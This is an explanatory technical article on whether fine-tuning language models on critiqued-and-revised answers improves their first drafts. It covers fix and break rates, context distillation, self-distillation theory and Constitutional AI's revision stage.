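# Does training on revised outputs teach good first drafts or only good revisions?

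## The critique-and-revise loop and how its results are scored

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, picking each token according to probabilities it computes from everything before it. The first answer it writes this way is often not the best it can produce. When the model is shown its answer, told of a fault and asked for another version, the new version is sometimes better. Developers can run this loop whenever a user asks something, which uses extra computing each time, or they can run it in advance and train the model on the improved answers. After that training, the model might write the improved answer straight away, or it might only be better at repairing a poor answer it already has in front of it, though both or neither could also be true.

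Suppose a critique-and-revise loop starts with the prompt "A coat costs 80 dollars after a 20% discount. What did it cost before?" The model's first answer, written without feedback, is the draft. In it, the model adds 20% of 80, which is 16, and answers 96 dollars. Next comes a critique, a text explaining what is wrong with the draft. Here, the critique is that the shop took 20% off the original price, so 80 dollars is 80% of that price. Using the prompt, draft and critique, the model then writes a revision, in which it divides 80 by 0.8 and answers 100 dollars.

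The critique may come from the model that wrote the draft, another model, a person or a program. It counts as external feedback if it contains information the model could not have got from the prompt, such as test results or an answer key. The critique of the coat answer is not external feedback, because all of it follows from the prompt. The same model is called the drafter when it answers from the prompt alone and the reviser when it also has a draft and feedback.

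### One record, four training examples

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples. Each example has a context, which the model reads, and a target, which it should write. At every position in the target, training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability it gives to the correct next token. Fine-tuning on a revision with only the prompt as context therefore raises log p(revision | prompt), the sum of the log-probabilities of the revision's tokens. The context influences the model's predictions, but the model isn't trained to write it. What the model learns to write therefore depends heavily on whether the draft and the critique are in the context, in the target, or left out.

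The coat record can become four different training examples.

| Format | What the model reads | What training acts on | What the model practises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct training on revisions | The prompt | The revision | Answering well from the prompt alone |
| Revising-step training | The prompt, the draft and often the critique | The revision | Repairing a draft |
| Whole-sequence training | The prompt | Draft, critique and revision as one text | Drafting, finding the fault and repairing it, in that order |
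| Token-by-token scoring | The prompt; the reviser also has the draft or feedback | The tokens of the drafter's own answer | Writing a draft that the reviser would find probable |

In direct training on revisions, the model reads the question about the coat and practises writing the 100-dollar answer. The example omits the wrong answer of 96 dollars, so the model gets no practice at spotting it. Constitutional AI, Anthropic's 2022 method for training a model against written principles, includes a stage of this kind. Revising-step training, which the reinforcement-learning method SCoRe develops furthest, puts the wrong answer in the context and does not directly train the first answer. The same parameters produce both answers, so first answers may still change as a side effect.

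Training on the whole sequence also teaches the model to reproduce the draft's mistakes. The log-probability of the full text is the sum of three terms: log p(draft | prompt) + log p(critique | prompt, draft) + log p(revision | prompt, draft, critique). Raising the first term trains the model to say that the coat cost 96 dollars. Developers can avoid this by leaving the draft's tokens out of the sum. The model still conditions on the draft when predicting the critique and revision, but it is not trained to produce it.

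Token-by-token scoring is on-policy, meaning that the current model writes the text it is trained on. The drafter first answers the coat question. The reviser, which is the same model with extra context, then computes the probability of every possible next token at each position in that answer. After "20% of", a reviser that has the critique in its context gives "80" a low probability. Training moves the drafter's probabilities towards the reviser's without having the drafter copy a finished revision. This is a kind of self-distillation, which trains a model to behave without some extra context as it does with that context.

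A model trained in any of these ways might give better answers after revising. To find out whether its drafting or its revising improved, an experimenter has to score the first draft and the revision separately.

### Scoring the two attempts

The first-attempt score is the quality or accuracy of the answer given from the prompt alone. The second-attempt score is the same measure after one revision, and the revision gain is the second minus the first. Where answers are simply right or wrong, two further numbers account for the gain. The fix rate is the share of wrong drafts that revising makes right, and the break rate is the share of right drafts that revising makes wrong. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes down how they combine. If a is the share of drafts that are right, f the fix rate and b the break rate, then

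revision gain = (1 − a) × f − a × b.

A model's revision gain can shrink during training even if the model revises as well as before. In a hypothetical example, a model gets 500 of 1,000 problems right in its drafts. Revising fixes 20% of the 500 wrong drafts, which adds 100 right answers, and breaks 10% of the 500 right ones, which removes 50, for a total of 550. After some training, 650 drafts are right and both rates are unchanged. Revising now fixes 70 of the 350 wrong drafts and breaks 65 of the 650 right ones, for a total of 655. The revision gain has dropped from 5 percentage points to 0.5 because there are fewer wrong drafts to fix and more right ones to break.

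With these rates the gain reaches zero when a = f / (f + b), or two thirds of drafts right. Past that point revising does net harm, and the harm grows as the drafter improves. Two of Zhang's measurements show this effect in real models. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, fixed 35.0% of its wrong answers on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and broke 19.1% of its right ones. The larger Llama-3.1-70B also fixed 35.0% of its wrong answers on BoolQ, a reading-comprehension test, but broke only 5.4% of its right ones. By both rates the larger model was at least as good a reviser. Yet revising raised the small model's score by 25.5 points and lowered the large one's by 1.1, because the small model began with about 17% of its answers right and the large one with about 89%.

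Published tables do not always use the same denominators, which can obscure how often revision fixes wrong answers or breaks right ones. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a coding model critique and rewrite its own programs for contest problems. Its score rose slightly, from 7.88% to 8.36%, with 2.30% of all problems newly solved and 1.82% newly lost. Because few of its first programs were right, this means the model fixed about 2.5% of its wrong programs and broke about 23% of its right ones.

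A gain of zero is also ambiguous, because a model that fixes 50 answers and breaks 50 has the same gain as one that fixes and breaks none. In one of Zhang's runs, a 7-billion-parameter model had 533 right answers both before and after revising, with no fixes or breaks recorded. The procedure had kept the original answer in almost every case.

The invented example holds the rates constant, but they may change in real training. The errors that remain after a model improves are probably the harder ones. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 answered 66% of maths problems correctly and fixed 26.8% of its errors unaided, while a DeepSeek model answered 94% correctly and fixed 16.7%. The second fix rate is uncertain because the DeepSeek model made only about 30 errors on 500 problems and fixed five. It is still plausible that more accurate models fix a smaller share of their errors,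 so a lower fix rate after training does not by itself prove that the model got worse at revising.

### The early dispute and what a fair test needs

The argument over whether models can revise their own work began with prompting, without training. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) used three separate prompts to have one model write a draft, give feedback on it and rewrite it. Earlier drafts and feedback stayed in the context, and the loop ran for up to four rounds. The average gain across seven tasks was about 20 points, mostly from tasks with many acceptable answers, such as writing more engaging dialogue. On maths, GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%, and in 94% of cases ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good.

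Later that year Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, reported that unaided revision made reasoning worse. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of revision and 89.0% after two. The models tested are long out of date, but the paper's account of the mistakes that led earlier experiments to find gains is still useful, because the same mistakes can spoil a test of a trained model.

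One mistake was to use the answer key to stop the loop as soon as an answer was right. GPT-3.5's score on GSM8K then rose from 75.9% to 84.3%, but without the key it was 75.1% after one revision. Stopping this way forces the break rate to zero, because right answers are never revised. In the invented example, it would raise the number of right answers from 550 to 600 without improving the model.

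A weak first prompt can also make revision look more effective than it is. One Self-Refine task asked for text containing 20 to 30 given words, but only the feedback prompt made clear that all of them had to appear. When Huang and colleagues put this requirement in the first prompt, the first-attempt score was 81.8%, well above the 67.0% that Self-Refine had reported after revision. Revising these better drafts lowered the score to 75.1%. Most of the apparent benefit of revision in the original task therefore came from clearer instructions.

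It is harder to show that revision is worth the extra computation. Three rounds of critique and rewriting take seven calls to the model, and a majority vote over seven independent attempts also beats a single attempt. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) counted every token that seven methods generated on maths problems and compared each method with voting that used the same number of tokens. No method was reliably better than voting. At 7 billion parameters, the largest size in the study, Self-Refine and a forced version of Reflexion (the model reflects on its mistakes and tries again) scored 3.6 to 10.1 points lower than voting. These are small models, and only two of the study's 36 comparisons remain significant after the strictest statistical correction. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that independent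 attempts also outperform successive ones in stronger models, including Gemini 2.5, and attributes the gap mainly to how widely the model explores possible solutions.

Equal token budgets also matter when scoring a trained model's first answers. If training makes those answers three times as long, some of the improvement may come from the extra length.

The choice of judge matters when a program can't check the answers. If a judge model selects the revisions used for training, the trained model will learn that judge's preferences, including any preference for length or a confident tone. The same judge will then give the trained model higher scores for those traits. Using a different judge or human readers can at least reveal the problem. Madaan and colleagues used GPT-4 as a proxy for human preference and compared its choices with people's on three tasks. Agreement ranged from 68% to 82%,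 so a model could score better with GPT-4 without producing outputs that people prefer.

Finally, the test should have the model revise both its own drafts and a fixed set used before and after training. Its own drafts show what a user would get, but they change with training, so the reviser faces different errors each time. A fixed set removes that difference. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave several models identical drafts to revise to an exact word count. On drafts written by Llama 3.1 8B, that model succeeded in 76.2% of cases and Qwen3 14B in 17.1%, so the quality of the starting text cannot explain the gap.

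Testing only on fixed drafts would also mislead, because models treat errors differently depending on whose they appear to be. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. Across 14 open models, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error appeared as the model's own. The effect is weaker with natural errors. When models were shown mistakes they had made and not corrected, but presented as somebody else's, they caught 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui attributes the gap to fine-tuning data in which corrections are rare, and fine-tuning on 5,306 texts that contain an error and its correction reduced the gap by 76%. This is evidence that training on corrections changes behaviour that training on finished answers does not. Because of the gap, a test that puts drafts in the user's message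 will tend to overstate how well a model revises its own work.

### How well models revise without special training

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest measurement. It tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions, and an answer passes only if it satisfies all of them. Each model wrote a first answer and could then revise it up to four times.

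Without feedback, the models' scores changed little. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 29.5% to 31.3% and GPT-5 from 27.5% to 29.1%, while GPT-4.1 fell from 23.4% to 21.8%. Scores rose much more when the models were told which checklist items they had failed. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4% with this feedback, whereas without it the model had only gone from 18.7% to 20.8%. When Lee and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro the complete checklist without telling it how to revise, it reached 75.8%. They conclude that the models can fix problems but struggle to identify them.

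That is probably right, with two reservations. First, a checklist gives the model the marking criteria, so part of the jump may be the weak-prompt problem again. The proper comparison would be a first attempt with the checklist already in the prompt. Second, GPT-4.1 did all the marking and the feedback came from its marks, so the 98.4% shows that a model can score well with GPT-4.1 once it has been told where GPT-4.1 took off marks.

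Jiang and colleagues use a program instead of a model judge. Their tasks have rules the program can check, such as an exact word count or a list of forbidden words, and after each attempt it reports every remaining violation. Within eight revisions, GPT-5.6 Sol satisfied all the rules in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%. The average over 19 models was 55.5%, and in failed runs the model often returned to a text it had already tried. Given precise feedback, the strongest models can therefore correct mechanical faults almost every time, but many smaller models still cannot do so reliably.

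Results from 2026 on unaided revision are much less uniform. In *SciΠvot* (2026), five models made judgement calls about research projects and then reviewed their choices twice. They could read more of the project before each review but were not told whether they had been right. In the first review they corrected 422 errors and introduced 302, and in the second they corrected 264 and introduced 305. Mean accuracy rose from 39.2% to 44.0% after the first review, then fell to 42.3% after the second.

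Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with Self-Refine when it was made to continue than when it could decide when to stop. Qin, Cao and Xie (2026) ran both versions in *ATLAS* as a baseline for their own method.

| Test | One attempt | Self-Refine, model may stop | Self-Refine, no early stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Verified (expert questions) | 48.0% | 53.0% | 58.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.1% | 80.6% | 82.3% |
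| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 83.3% | 82.8% | 85.4% |

The gains in the last column are real, though the extra rounds cost money. On the science questions, majority voting did no better than a single attempt, which is a reason not to assume that Mirzaei's result for small models also holds for large ones. On a fourth test, which used visual puzzles, voting scored higher than both versions of Self-Refine.

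The type of task explains some of the disagreement. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) included SAT, a logic problem in which the solver must find true-or-false values that satisfy a long formula. These values are hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised its accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% by revising its own answers, without making any right answers wrong. On multiple-choice reasoning puzzles, the same model corrected about 20% of its errors but changed about 38% of its right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell by half a percentage point. Among those puzzles, revising tended to help more on the types whose answers were easier to check.

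The wording of the revision request also affects accuracy. Zhang gave 11 open models five different instructions for revising the same BoolQ answers. All five lowered average accuracy, though the neutral one lowered it least. With instructions that pushed harder for a change, more answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) had people and models revise answers under the same conditions. Crowd workers raised their accuracy on multiple-choice maths questions from 83.0% to 88.0%, while the accuracy of each of the five models changed by no more than about 1.5 percentage points. Two newer models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, showed the same pattern. Tao and colleagues go further than most in arguing that a model that only rereads its own answer gets no new information about the right one, so revising amounts to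 answering again.

The SAT results are hard to reconcile with that as a general rule. Checking an answer against a formula also adds no outside information, but the model may not have done this check while drafting, and the check can show that the draft is wrong. The argument fits better where the model has no check that is easier than solving the problem from scratch. None of these experiments trained the models to revise, although the companies that built the models may have.

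## What fine-tuning on a revision can and cannot pass on

A model trained directly on revisions has to produce each revision without the draft and critique that led to it. Even without experiments, we can use probability theory to work out part of what the model can learn this way.

### What the training aims at

Write x for the prompt, d for the draft, c for the critique and y for the revision. The loop produces a draft with probability p(d|x), then a critique with probability p(c|x,d), then a revision with probability p(y|x,d,c). The training data keep only x and y, so the probability of a revision given its prompt adds up every route that could have led to it:

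p(y|x) = sum over all d and c of p(d|x) × p(c|x,d) × p(y|x,d,c).

For the coat problem, one draft might give an answer of 96 dollars and another 64, and each would get its own critique. Every combination of draft and critique that leads to "100 dollars" adds to the probability of that answer.

Papers on this kind of training call the model that learns the student and the better-informed model it learns from the teacher. Here the student is the drafter and the teacher is the reviser. If the student gives a revision the probability q(y|x), its loss on that example is −log q(y|x), and the average loss has two parts:

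average loss = H(Y|X) + KL(p ‖ q).

H(Y|X) is the entropy of the revision given the prompt, which measures how uncertain the revision is to someone who knows only the prompt. A certain outcome has 0 bits of entropy and a fair coin flip has 1 bit. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between two distributions and is zero only when they are the same. Training can reduce the mismatch but not the entropy, so the best possible student has q(y|x) = p(y|x) and a loss of H(Y|X).

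The reviser has less uncertainty to deal with, H(Y|X,D,C), because it also sees the draft and the critique. The difference is the mutual information

I(Y; D,C | X) = H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,D,C),

which is how many bits the draft and critique reveal about the revision beyond what the prompt reveals.

This gap can be harmless, so it does not measure the skill that fine-tuning fails to pass on. Suppose half the drafts for the coat problem use decimals and half use fractions, and the reviser keeps the draft's notation, dividing 80 by 0.8 or by 4/5. If the revisions differ in no other way, the gap is exactly 1 bit. The student, which sees no draft, uses each notation half the time and always answers 100 dollars.

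The same holds whenever the quality of an answer, r(x,y), depends only on the prompt x and the answer y. The average quality of the revisions is the average of r(x,y) when y follows p(y|x), and the student's average is the same calculation with q(y|x). When q equals p, the two averages are equal, however large the gap is.

### Context distillation

Before anyone applied the idea to critiques, developers were training models to act as if they had a helpful text in front of them. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) called this context distillation. A prompt of 14 example conversations, about 4,600 words long, made a language model act as a polite and helpful assistant. To avoid supplying the prompt every time, Askell and colleagues trained a copy of the model to give text without the prompt the same probabilities that the original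 gave it with the prompt. Because the context C was the same in every example, there was no hidden variation to average over and the information gap was zero. Even so, people who compared the two preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time, which Askell and colleagues call weak evidence of a small loss. If the loss is real, it comes from imperfect training rather than missing information.

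*Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) describes a general form of the method, in which the developer chooses what the teacher reads, what the student reads and which part of the teacher's output the student has to reproduce. Direct training on revisions is the case where only the teacher sees the draft and critique. In one experiment, an 11-billion-parameter model scored 43.4 on a measure of overlap with reference answers with the task instructions and 9.0 without them. After distillation, it scored 34.7 without them. Snell and colleagues treat the teacher's score as a ceiling on the student's in most cases, which agrees with the derivation above.

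### Three critics

Suppose a critic sees only the prompt and the draft, and revision raises the share of right answers from 50% to 80%. A student that learns to imitate the revisions perfectly will then get 80% right from the prompt alone. Its first drafts will be as accurate as the revisions, but it will also reproduce the wrong revisions 20% of the time.

A student can sometimes beat that figure. If every prompt has an 80% chance of a right revision, a student that always gives its most probable answer, instead of sampling at random, will always be right. But if the reviser is always right on four prompts in five and always wrong on the fifth, choosing the most probable answer doesn't help. The developer could also use a checker to discard the wrong revisions, so that the target becomes p(y|x, right), though the checker brings in knowledge that the critic did not have. *Expanding the Capabilities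 of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that this filtering is a special case of a broader objective. That objective scores the revision but updates the first answer, and it can reweight each revision by how probable it was without the feedback.

The second critic has information that the prompt leaves out. A client asks for the height of a tower, and a coin flip has decided whether this client wants metres or feet. The critic has seen the coin, so the critique names the unit and the reviser satisfies the client 100% of the time. The student sees the same request from both kinds of client and satisfies 50% of them. The gap is again 1 bit, as with decimals and fractions, but here it lowers the success rate by 50 percentage points because the quality of the answer depends on the coin. A million more examples would give the student a more exact estimate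 of the even odds but would not raise its success rate.

Researchers who train robots and game-playing agents met this problem earlier. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove that a student with less information than its teacher learns the teacher's average behavior across the situations the student can't tell apart. In one example, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end. The teacher sees the goal and walks straight to it, half the time to the left and half to the right. The student sees only a few squares, and after perfect imitation it steps left or right at random until one end comes into view.

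The average can be worse than what a student could learn without a teacher. Weihs and colleagues also describe a room with three unlocked doors. One hides a reward of 2, and each of the other two carries a penalty of 2. A fourth door gives a reward of 1 but needs a code. The teacher knows which unlocked door has the reward and always opens it. A student that imitates the teacher picks one of the three at random and loses two thirds of a point on average, although it could gain 1 by learning the code.

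The tower example has the same problem as the coded door. The student could give both units or ask the client which one to use, but the reviser never needs to do either, so no training example shows it. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) makes the same point about exploration and uses a prior over the value of exploring to make up for the missing demonstrations. According to *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022), a student that trains on its own attempts can come close to its teacher's average performance if it can discover the hidden fact along the way and recover from early mistakes. A single written answer gives the student no chance to do this, though a conversation might.

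The third critic has the answer key to a set of maths problems, and its critiques bring every revision to the right answer. Each problem has only one right answer, so the prompt determines the answer and a perfect student scores 100% on the training prompts. The student could do this by learning to solve the problems or by memorising the answers. The training loss is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show how well the student will do on new problems.

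This can also happen without an answer key, because several rules often fit the same training prompts. Snell and colleagues gave each of four classification tasks an index number and trained a student to perform the task that went with the number. When each task came with its own kind of text, the student scored 68% with the right number, but it still did the usual task for that text 61% of the time when the number was wrong, so it had largely learned to go by the text. After they mixed the texts across the tasks, the figures were 70% and 16%. A student could learn the wrong rule from revisions in the same way. If a critic asks for more caution only on medical questions, the student may learn to be careful where mistakes are dangerous, or only when a prompt mentions a drug.

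### When the answer needs more steps than the student can take

The derivation assumes that the student can represent p(y|x), which it can't do for some tasks. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, processes each token through a fixed number of layers. For a longer chain of dependent steps, it has to write intermediate results and read them back. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) lists problems that standard transformers can't solve on large inputs without such steps, including whether two points in a graph are connected. A few extra steps help little, but a number proportional to the input length lets transformers solve substantially more problems. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) tested transformers on four arithmetic problems. On the three that are inherently serial, they needed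 written steps to express the right function.

A draft and a critique can serve as those steps. If the draft tries one option, the critique rules it out and the revision states only another, the student has to reach the conclusion without the elimination that produced it. The coat revision is easier to learn because its answer includes the division. How well the student can learn from a revision therefore depends on how much of the working it keeps.

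In experiments, training models to answer without writing out their working has both succeeded and failed. Snell and colleagues trained a small model to add eight-digit numbers by writing out its working, then trained it to give the sum directly. Direct accuracy rose from 0% to 94.7%, slightly above the 93% scored by the teacher, which wrote out its working. Shallow networks can do addition in parallel, which may be why it fitted into so few steps. The same method raised accuracy only from 1% to 17% in a second, more general model. Results were worse on school maths problems. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes an older experiment in which fine-tuning a model with 6 billion parameters to answer without steps cut its accuracy from 20.6% to 5.2%.

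A student that can't represent the target still moves towards it. *PAST* (Feng, Feng and Chen, 2026) proves that limiting what the student can represent doesn't change the target, only how close the student can get to it. RISE, a method for training models to revise over several turns, starts from a related argument about capacity.

### Privileged information and token-by-token matching

Most of the 2026 theory concerns on-policy self-distillation, in which a teacher scores the student's own answers token by token. The teacher reads extra text, called privileged information, which can be a critique but is more often a worked solution. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) traces the term to Vapnik and Vashist (2009). *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measures the richness of this information by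 how many bits it reveals about an ideal answer.

Feng and colleagues derive a token-level version of the result above. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) and *Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) derive it too. At each position, the best student outputs the average of the teacher's predictions over all the privileged texts the teacher might have had. The remaining loss is the mutual information between the next token and the privileged text. This holds when the loss is the KL divergence from teacher to student. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the reverse direction, for which the optimum is a normalised geometric mean of the teacher's predictions.

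A student that matches finished revisions scores as well as they do, but this guarantee does not extend to a student that matches the teacher token by token on the student's own answers. Feng and colleagues prove that such a student may gain nothing, even from a teacher that is always right. In a small example of how this can happen, an answer consists of ten symbols, each heads or tails, and is right only if all ten are the same. A student that picks at random is right once in 512 attempts on average. The teacher sees the student's whole attempt in advance and predicts its last symbol at every position, so an answer written by the teacher would always be right. But that last symbol is heads half the time, whatever the student has written so far. The teacher's average prediction is therefore an even split, and the student gains nothing by matching it because it already picks heads half the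 time.

After fine-tuning on the teacher's finished answers, the student would score 100% here with an information gap of 1 bit. Each answer is ten heads or ten tails, so the student only has to repeat its own first symbol.

In real models, the privileged information matters most where the student has gone wrong. Hossain and colleagues cut off a small model's maths answers partway through and let the model continue, with or without seeing the solution. On attempts that had originally failed, it reached the right answer 77% of the time with the solution and 37% without. On attempts that had originally succeeded, the figures were 99% and 95%. A model more than twice the size showed a smaller gap on failed attempts, with 67% correct with the solution and 50% without. A maths problem always determines its answer, so the smaller model lacked the ability to work it out, and the larger model had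 more of that ability.

Yang and colleagues found that this training can also do damage. Accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell, while the student referred more and more often to a "reference solution" that it had never received. They argue that the remaining loss keeps pushing the student to link each problem with its stored solution. This is plausible, because when each problem has only one stored solution, the student can get below the supposed minimum loss by memorising. But the references to a solution may have a simpler explanation. If the teacher tends to mention its reference solution whatever the solution says, the phrase remains after averaging, and a student that matches the average will copy it.

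A teacher with less privileged information may therefore teach better. *Better than Your Teacher* (2024) analyses this trade-off. More privileged information improves the teacher but makes it harder to imitate, so the method keeps the teacher's behaviour close to that of a teacher without it. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) trains one model as both teacher and student, with a setting that shifts the emphasis between the two roles.

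Robert and Qader go further and conclude that privileged information helps only if the student can reconstruct it at test time. This is a good warning about hidden preferences but too strict as a rule. In the coat example, the student can't reconstruct which notation the draft used, and this does no harm. They also rank types of privileged information, with final answers at the risky end and error feedback at the safe end. That ranking needs care with critiques, because feedback on an error doesn't always follow from the prompt. "You took 20% of the wrong price" does, but "this client wants feet" does not.

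### Predictions for experiments

If the critic used only information in the prompt and the revisions include their reasoning, the first-attempt score after training should come close to the second-attempt score before training. The comparison has to use new prompts, because the student may have memorised answers to the training prompts, even those determined by chance. If the score falls short, changing one factor at a time should show why.

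| Suspected cause | Change to make | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The critique held facts missing from the prompt | Add those facts to the student's prompt | The first-attempt score rises to the old second-attempt score |
| The answer needs more steps than the student can take | Let the student write out its working | The score rises, most of all on problems with many dependent steps |
| The training prompts fit several rules | Train on more varied prompts | Scores on new prompts move closer to those on training prompts |

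A gain after training on revisions does not prove that the feedback caused it. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, trained a small Qwen model with teachers that were given different amounts of the solution. The student gained 2.4 percentage points on maths problems when the teacher was given the final answer, 1.8 when it was given no solution, and 1.7 when it was given the answer to a different problem. Most of the benefit probably came from running the teacher in a mode meant for long reasoning while the student answered directly. Giving the teacher a polished worked solution added 1.3 points over no solution, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. An experiment on revisions needs the same controls, with the critique removed or replaced by one written about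 another prompt.

This account can't be used to predict how well the student will revise, because the reviser's distribution p(y|x,d,c) affects the target only through a sum, and many different revisers, good and bad, give the same sum. Fix and break rates could rise or fall even if the student's first answers match the revisions exactly.

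## Fine-tuning the original prompt on the finished revision

Direct training on revisions became widely known through *Constitutional AI*, which Anthropic published in December 2022. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train an assistant to turn down harmful requests and explain why, without paying people to label harmful answers. Their method trains on revisions only in its first stage, which is fine-tuning. The second stage improves the model by reinforcement learning, using an AI model's judgements of which answers are less harmful.

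### How Constitutional AI makes its training data

The drafter was a "helpful-only" model. Anthropic had trained it by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answers people prefer, using only preferences about helpfulness. Such a model tends to comply with harmful requests. Bai and colleagues gave it red-team prompts, conversations meant to bait a model into a harmful answer. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app for it.

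A fixed instruction then asks the model to identify what is harmful in its answer, and the model writes that breaking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. A second instruction asks it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the model now advises against the break-in. These two instructions make up one principle. The constitution for this stage had 16 principles, many of them similar, and each round of critique and revision used one chosen at random. The prompt also included worked examples, because the model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision.

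A prompt followed by a revision has the same format as a prompt followed by a draft, so the revision can be critiqued and revised again. Bai and colleagues ran four rounds of this on each prompt. They then dropped the drafts, critiques and principles and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the prompts and revisions. A pretrained model has learned to predict text but has not been trained as an assistant.

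People wrote 42,496 of the 182,831 red-team prompts, and a model wrote the rest. Each prompt had four revised answers, 731,324 in all. To keep the student helpful, Bai and colleagues added 135,296 ordinary requests, each with two unrevised answers from the helpful-only model. Training made one pass through the data.

The student can't identify the principle behind a revision, but a judge can rate harmlessness without knowing the principle. A perfect student would therefore match the average harmlessness of the revisions it trained on. That average covers all four rounds, not just the last, because the training set mixed revisions from every round.

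### Harmlessness of the revisions and of the student

Bai and colleagues scored the revisions with a preference model, which predicts which of two answers people would choose. Scores for harmlessness, and for helpfulness and harmlessness combined, rose with every round, while scores for helpfulness alone fell. The later gains are the least certain, because preference models become less reliable at high scores. In the samples the researchers read, the first revision almost always removed most of the harm and later ones changed little. For a prompt asking how to steal from a grocery store, the second critique described the existing revision as perfect, and the fourth was that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children.

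Bai and colleagues also had models revise their drafts without first writing a critique. Writing a critique made small models' revisions more harmless but made almost no difference in large models. Even the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or exaggerated critiques and still produced a better answer. In large models, then, the instruction to remove harmful content probably accounted for most of the improvement. If so, this stage is close to context distillation, because it trains the model to respond as if that instruction were in the prompt. A fair test would also give the helpful-only model the instruction in its first prompt.

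Crowdworkers talked to two models at once and chose the better answer at each turn. Their choices determined each model's Elo score, a rating also used in chess. The student was more harmless than the helpful-only model but less harmless than a model trained on human preferences about both helpfulness and harmlessness. It was less helpful than either of them, but more helpful and more harmless than the pretrained model it started from.

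When two answers were equally harmless, crowdworkers were told to prefer the one that engaged with the question over an evasive refusal. Because the model trained on human preferences often refused without giving a reason, this rule probably lowered its harmlessness score, but the model still scored higher than the student.

### The missing comparison

These results don't show whether the student's first answers were as good as the revisions. The preference model scored the revisions on a set of red-team prompts, while crowdworkers scored the student in conversations they improvised. With little extra work, the student could have answered the same red-team prompts once, and the same preference model could have scored its answers.

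Bai and colleagues also trained a series of student models on one, two, three and four rounds of revisions. The paper does not report these models' scores, which could have shown whether the benefit of later rounds carries over into first answers.

The comparison with the helpful-only model has a separate weakness because the student didn't start from that model. The student never went through the reinforcement learning that had made the drafter helpful, and learned helpfulness only by copying the drafter's answers. Its lower helpfulness could come from this, from the revisions, or from both. Fine-tuning the same pretrained model on the drafter's unrevised answers would separate the two effects. Bai and colleagues also didn't measure how well the student could revise, before or after training.

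### Revised summaries

Eight months earlier, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022) had come closer to the missing comparison in a much smaller experiment. InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, summarised 100 Reddit posts. The researchers wrote feedback on each summary, and InstructGPT wrote 20 revisions of each. They kept the revision most similar to the feedback, because the feedback often described what a good summary would contain, and then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the posts and the chosen revisions. OpenAI didn't offer fine-tuning of InstructGPT at the time, so here too the student and the drafter were different models.

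Human evaluators compared the models' summaries with those Reddit users had written of their own posts. On the posts used for training, they preferred InstructGPT's drafts to the human summaries 39.3% of the time and the chosen revisions 54.0% of the time, so revision added 14.7 points. On 100 new posts, they preferred InstructGPT's summaries 35.0% of the time and the student's first answers 51.0% of the time, a difference of 16.0 points.

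The theory predicts this result when the critic uses only what is in the prompt, but the experiment is too small to confirm it. The standard errors are 3.5 points for the revisions and 5.0 for the student, so the true difference could plausibly range from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 9.

A year later, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues named the method imitation learning from language feedback and repeated it with up to 5,000 posts (*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, 2023). Paid annotators now wrote the feedback, which had to address the most important shortcoming of each summary. The model wrote five revisions of each summary, then picked one by estimating how likely each was to have incorporated the feedback. The annotators also wrote their own summary of each post, so training on revisions could be compared with training on human writing.

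The table gives the share of comparisons in which evaluators preferred each model's summary to a human one.

| Who wrote the summary | 2022, trained on 100 examples | 2023, trained on 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on revisions | 51.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on human summaries | not tested | 28.9% |
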